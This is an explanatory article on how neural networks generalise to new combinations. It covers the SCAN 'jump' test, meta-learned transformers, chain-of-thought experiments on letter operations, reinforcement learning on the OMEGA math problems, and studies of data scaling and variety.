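When researchers choose all the training data, they know which combinations are new to the network. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced a widely used test of this kind, SCAN, to examine an argument that Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made in 1988. Anyone who understands "run", "jump" and "run twice" also understands "jump twice", and Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks lack this ability.

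### A verb without its combinations

In SCAN, a network translates commands in simplified English into sequences of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. The command "jump around right" means turning right and jumping, four times.

There are 34 basic phrases, such as "jump", "jump left" and "turn around right". Each can stand alone or be followed by "twice" or "thrice", which gives 102 phrases. Any two of these can be joined by "and" or "after", so the total is 102 + 2 × 102² = 20,910 commands.

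Lake and Baroni trained 180 designs of recurrent network and held out different commands for each test. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs, for the design that did best on each test and for the one that did best overall.

| Commands held out | Best design for this test | Best design overall |
|---|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.8 | 99.7 |
| All that need 24 or more actions | 20.8 | 13.8 |
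| All combinations with "turn left" | 90.3 | 90.0 |
| All combinations with "jump" | 1.2 | 0.08 |

In the second test, the training commands needed at most 22 actions. Some errors occurred because the networks stopped too early. When Lake and Baroni forced them to continue to the correct length, the best score rose from 20.8% to 60.2%. Accuracy still fell from 96% on commands with 24 actions to 23% on those with 48.

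In the last two tests, training included the held-out command on its own ("turn left" or "jump") and every combination of the other commands. The results differ because the action LTURN also occurs in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left", so the networks could learn how to use it in a longer sequence. JUMP occurred only as the complete answer to "jump". The network's internal state for "run" was similar to its state for "look" (cosine similarity 0.73), but the state closest to the one for "jump" had a similarity of only 0.15.

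These recurrent networks could represent the rule, since they handled combinations with "jump" almost perfectly after training on a random four fifths of the commands. When "jump" appeared only on its own in training, they learned a different rule. The training data allowed this, because a rule that "jump" never combines with other words also fits them perfectly. Lake and Baroni acknowledge that a network may have too little evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. A direct reply, *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation.

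Even the networks that did well on "turn left" made strange mistakes. One handled "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but got "jump right and turn left" wrong. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), later tests that put familiar words in new combinations gave much more evidence of systematic generalisation, though the networks still did not fully learn the rules. Convolutional networks also did better than recurrent ones, but their errors followed no clear pattern.

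### Training on thousands of small languages

Lake and Baroni's later paper, *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), keeps a standard transformer but trains it with a method called meta-learning for compositionality. The training consists of 100,000 short episodes, each with its own randomly generated language. In each episode the network receives some instructions with their answers and must then answer new instructions in the same language. Word meanings change between episodes, so the network has to work them out from the examples. Its parameters stay fixed during testing.

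The researchers gave the same test to the network and to 25 people. In one version of the test language, "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. Three other words combine these:

- "Dax fep" is red, red, red.
- "Wif blicket dax" is green, red, green.
- "Dax kiki lug" is blue, red, because "kiki" reverses the order of what stands on either side.

The instruction "wif blicket dax kiki lug" therefore means blue, green, red, green. After 14 worked examples, people answered 80.7% of the new instructions correctly, and the network 82.4%. When the answer was longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%.

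These scores are close partly because of how the network was trained. Lake and Baroni included typical human errors in its training answers, at about the rate people made them. When the network gave its most probable answer instead of a random sample, the best of its ten runs made no errors. The experiment therefore shows that a standard transformer can learn both to combine new words systematically and to imitate human errors.

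The method also solved the "jump" test, with an error rate of 0.22%, compared with 99.27% for the same architecture trained in the ordinary way. For this test, the episodes swapped the meanings of words of the same type. These swaps effectively provide the information missing from the original test, that "jump" belongs with "walk" and "run".

The network still got every command wrong when SCAN required longer action sequences than in training. It also failed completely on three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS, a benchmark for translating English sentences into logical formulas. Lake and Baroni conclude that the network can generalise compositionally from the examples in an episode to a different question, but only when the episode resembles those in training. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* describes a similar success, in which networks trained on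 many tasks handled combinations of colours and animals that were missing from the examples.

### Correct steps followed by a wrong answer

Neither SCAN nor the invented languages asked the network to write intermediate steps. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, a different team from the one behind *Shattered Compositionality*, trained small language models from scratch to write a chain of thought. The tasks use two operations on strings of letters:

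- F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on, starting again at A after Z.
- F2 moves the first letter to the end.

Given APPL and the instruction "F1, F2", the model should write the intermediate string NCCY and then the answer, CCYN.

These operations form four ordered pairs. Models trained on three of the pairs made no errors on those three, but only 0.01% of their answers to the fourth were correct. Their intermediate strings for the fourth pair were always correct.

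In one example, a model trained only on F1 followed by F2 was asked to apply F1 twice to HUSP. It correctly wrote UHFC for the first step, then answered HFCU, which is the result of applying F2 to UHFC. Both steps were valid operations, but the second should have been F1 again, which moves every letter another 13 places and brings back HUSP.

The training data explain why this mistake is so common. If they leave out F2 followed by F2, every training example that starts with F2 continues with F1. The rule "after F2, apply F1" then fits the data as well as the rule "apply whichever operation comes second in the instruction". This makes leaving out one pair of four a harsh test. With ten operations and one missing pair, nine other pairs would start with F2, and the wrong rule would no longer fit.

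Even the few correct answers seem to be coincidences. For a string such as ANAN, both operations give NANA, so a model that applies the wrong one still gives the right answer. Of the 456,976 four-letter strings, 26 have this property, or about 0.006%, which rounds to the observed 0.01%. When Zhao and colleagues exclude such strings, the correct answers disappear.

Models can also reach the right answer through the wrong steps. F1 and F2 give the same result in either order, so a model trained only on "F1, F2" got every answer to "F2, F1" right while writing the wrong intermediate string every time. When the researchers combined F2 with a third operation, reversal, the order mattered, and both the steps and the answers were always wrong. The correct answers here cannot come from pretraining, unlike the correct products GPT-3 gave after faulty steps in "Faith and Fate".

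Changes of length caused similar failures. Models trained only on four-letter strings got no string of two, three, five or six letters completely right. One model turned the five-letter string IGLLQ into the four-letter answer TYYV. But training data of a single length contain no evidence that longer inputs need longer answers. The counting models of Zhou and colleagues also failed after training on a single length, and the letter models did better when trained on text of varied lengths.

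The tests of format inserted, deleted or replaced symbols in the question, and accuracy fell steadily as the number of changes grew. Some of these changes alter the problem as well as its format. For example, deleting one of two operations leaves a one-step problem, and models trained only on two-step problems also failed on one-step problems.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the gap between training and test distributions governs how well a chain of thought works. They support this with a bound on the test loss that adds a term for this gap to the training loss, as Ben-David and colleagues' bound does. On inputs that training could never have produced, both bounds allow any loss up to the maximum, so they are the same for easy and hard kinds of novelty. In SCAN, the gap is as large as possible for the held-out combinations of both "turn left" and "jump", yet the best score was 90.3% for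 "turn left" and 1.2% for "jump".

### Do larger models make the same mistakes?

Small models trained on letter puzzles may behave differently from large language models, so Zhao and colleagues tested this in two ways. They trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch, and all of them failed in similar ways. They also fine-tuned two pretrained models on the letter tasks. The table shows the percentage of questions for which both the steps and the answer were correct.

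| Test | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Qwen3, 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of operations used in training | 100 | 100 |
| Missing pair | 8.52 | 0.01 |
| One step instead of two | 0 | 0 |
| Three steps instead of two | 0 | 0.26 |
| 5% noise in the question | 32.30 | 9.96 |

A larger model and general pretraining therefore did not prevent the failure. However, the fine-tuning was long and narrow, with 24,000 steps of 128 examples each, or about 3 million examples. The models had answered at random before it, so everything they learned about F1 and F2 came from data that permitted the shortcut.

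The experiment does not test whether a large model can combine skills it learned from varied text or follow a verbal explanation of the two operations.

### Mathematical skills after reinforcement learning

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with a model that already had some relevant skills. The team, which includes Nouha Dziri of "Faith and Fate", wrote 40 programs that generate mathematical problems of adjustable difficulty. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on 1,000 problems at a time. They then tested it on harder problems of the same type, problems that combine two skills, and problems for which the practised method does not work.

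The table shows changes in accuracy after training, in percentage points.

| Test | Problems like those in training | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| Harder logic puzzles | +61 | +53 |
| Harder geometry problems | +31 | +8 |
| Two best-matched pairs of skills | not listed | +7.5 and +15 |
| Matrix rank by a different method | +56 | −30 |

Training on easier problems could improve accuracy on harder ones, but the gains shrank as difficulty increased. In problems about greatest common divisors, training on the two easiest levels raised accuracy on the third level from 6% to 10%. Training on the four easiest levels left accuracy on the fifth at 3%.

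For the second kind of test, the model practised each skill separately. It improved by nearly 70 points on one skill, rotating polygons, but by only a few points or not at all on most problems that combined two skills. Gains on the two best pairs of skills were smaller when the researchers replaced either skill with a related one. Sun and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning can help a model combine two skills only when they are closely related and well practised.

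Some of these problems require more than joining two practised skills. In one example, the model trains on finding greatest common divisors of whole numbers and real roots of polynomials. It then has to find the greatest common divisor of

$$x^5+x^3-x^2-1 = (x^2+1)(x^3-1) \quad\text{and}\quad x^4-3x^2-4 = (x^2+1)(x^2-4)$$

The answer is x² + 1, which has no real roots. The two polynomials have no real roots in common (the first has 1, the second has 2 and −2), so a model can't find the answer from the real roots alone. It also has to know how to factorise a polynomial without using its roots, so failure on such a problem is weaker evidence against compositional generalisation than failure on "jump twice".

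The model made almost no progress on the third kind of test. In one family, it practised solving equations by trying likely fractions. No fraction solves the test equation x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0, but substituting x = t − 2/t turns it into a quadratic equation in t⁵. Accuracy on problems of this kind mostly stayed near zero. It rose by 10 points in one setting, but only because the practised method still worked on the simplest problems there. On matrix rank, the model solved 70% of the test problems before training, and its accuracy then fell by 30 points, so practising one method made it worse at problems that needed another.

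"OMEGA" controls the data used in reinforcement learning but not the pretraining data. Its results also come from short training runs on small Qwen models, so they do not show what reinforcement learning can achieve in much larger runs.

### More data or more varied data

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) were more optimistic in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. They found that standard neural networks learned to generalise across tasks with shared parts when data and model size were simply increased. The result held for several ways of encoding the tasks, provided the training distribution covered enough of the possible tasks.

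*Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, by Redhardt and colleagues, found that when the networks succeeded, a linear function of their internal activations could recover the separate parts of a task. It also found that a measure based on this work correlates with image generators' failures to combine known concepts.

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained vision models while varying the number of examples, the diversity of concepts and the share of combinations in the training set. Greater variety improved generalisation to new combinations, but more data alone did not. This is compatible with the findings of Redhardt and colleagues, whose coverage condition also concerns the variety of the training data.

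Earlier work on language gave similar results. *-CFQ* (2020) extends a benchmark in which a model turns questions into database queries. Models had difficulty with new combinations at every size of training set, though more data kept helping. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes experiments by Qiu and others on similar tasks, in which larger fine-tuned models generally did no better than smaller ones, or did worse. When models learned from examples in the prompt instead, larger ones did better than smaller ones, but smaller fine-tuned models did better still.

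Uselis and colleagues proved that a network with a suitable internal structure can generalise perfectly from few combinations. A simple additive structure illustrates how this is possible. Suppose a network represents a coloured shape as the sum of one vector for the colour and another for the shape. Then

$$\text{red circle} = \text{red square} + \text{blue circle} - \text{blue square}$$

and three combinations determine the fourth. With 10 colours and 10 shapes, 19 well-chosen combinations determine all 100. Showing every colour on a square and every shape in red would be enough. But if red things were always square and square things always red, no number of examples would separate the two. DINO and CLIP, two widely used vision models, did better than chance on new combinations in the tests by Uselis and colleagues but were far from perfect, so they may have only part of the necessary structure.

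### How many combinations training needs

When Lake and Baroni trained a network on a random 1% of the commands in SCAN, or about 210, it got about 5% of the others right. With 2% it got 54% right, and with 4%, or about 840 commands, it got 93%. Even at 2%, every test phrase without "and" or "after" had already occurred in training, eight times on average, so only the pairing of phrases was new.

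For a word that the network has met only on its own, a few combinations make a large difference. There are 7,706 commands that combine "jump" with other words. Lake and Baroni added some of them to the training set and tested the network on the rest:

| Combinations with "jump" in training | Accuracy on the others (%) |
|---|---|
| 8 | 38.3 |
| 16 | 77.8 |
| 32 | 88.4 |

With 32 examples, training covered only 0.4% of the combinations, so the network does far more than memorise, although a person would arguably need no examples. The gradual rise resembles that of Chang and colleagues' models, which improved as the number of shared contexts increased. Zhao and colleagues' letter models also learned a missing pair of operations quickly when that pair made up only about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data.

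The training examples have to differ from one another. In a small translation experiment, Lake and Baroni added 1,000 copies of the sentence "I am daxy" and its French translation to the training data. The network then correctly translated only one of eight new phrases with "daxy", and failed on phrases such as "you are daxy". It correctly translated the same eight phrases with "tired" in place of "daxy". "Tired" had appeared in 80 different constructions in the training data.

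Training on a fixed share of the combinations is not enough if the vocabulary is small. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), a simulated robot learned commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun. Training covered a third of the possible commands in each case. With 6 verbs, 6 adjectives and 5 nouns (180 commands), the robot succeeded on 85.1% of the untrained commands. With 4 verbs, 4 adjectives and 3 nouns (48 commands), it succeeded on 29%. Each verb appeared in about 10 training commands in the first case and 4 in the second. The smaller vocabulary also meant fewer training commands in total, so the experiment does not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

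Some skills can be combined without training on examples that combine them. Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition*, combine separately trained models by multiplying their probabilities for each next token and correcting for what the models have in common. If one model copies text but changes A to B, and another copies it but changes C to D, the combination makes both changes. They prove that this works when each skill controls its own part of the output and no step requires two skills at once. SCAN's "jump twice" does not meet these conditions, because the verb and "twice" together determine the same two actions.
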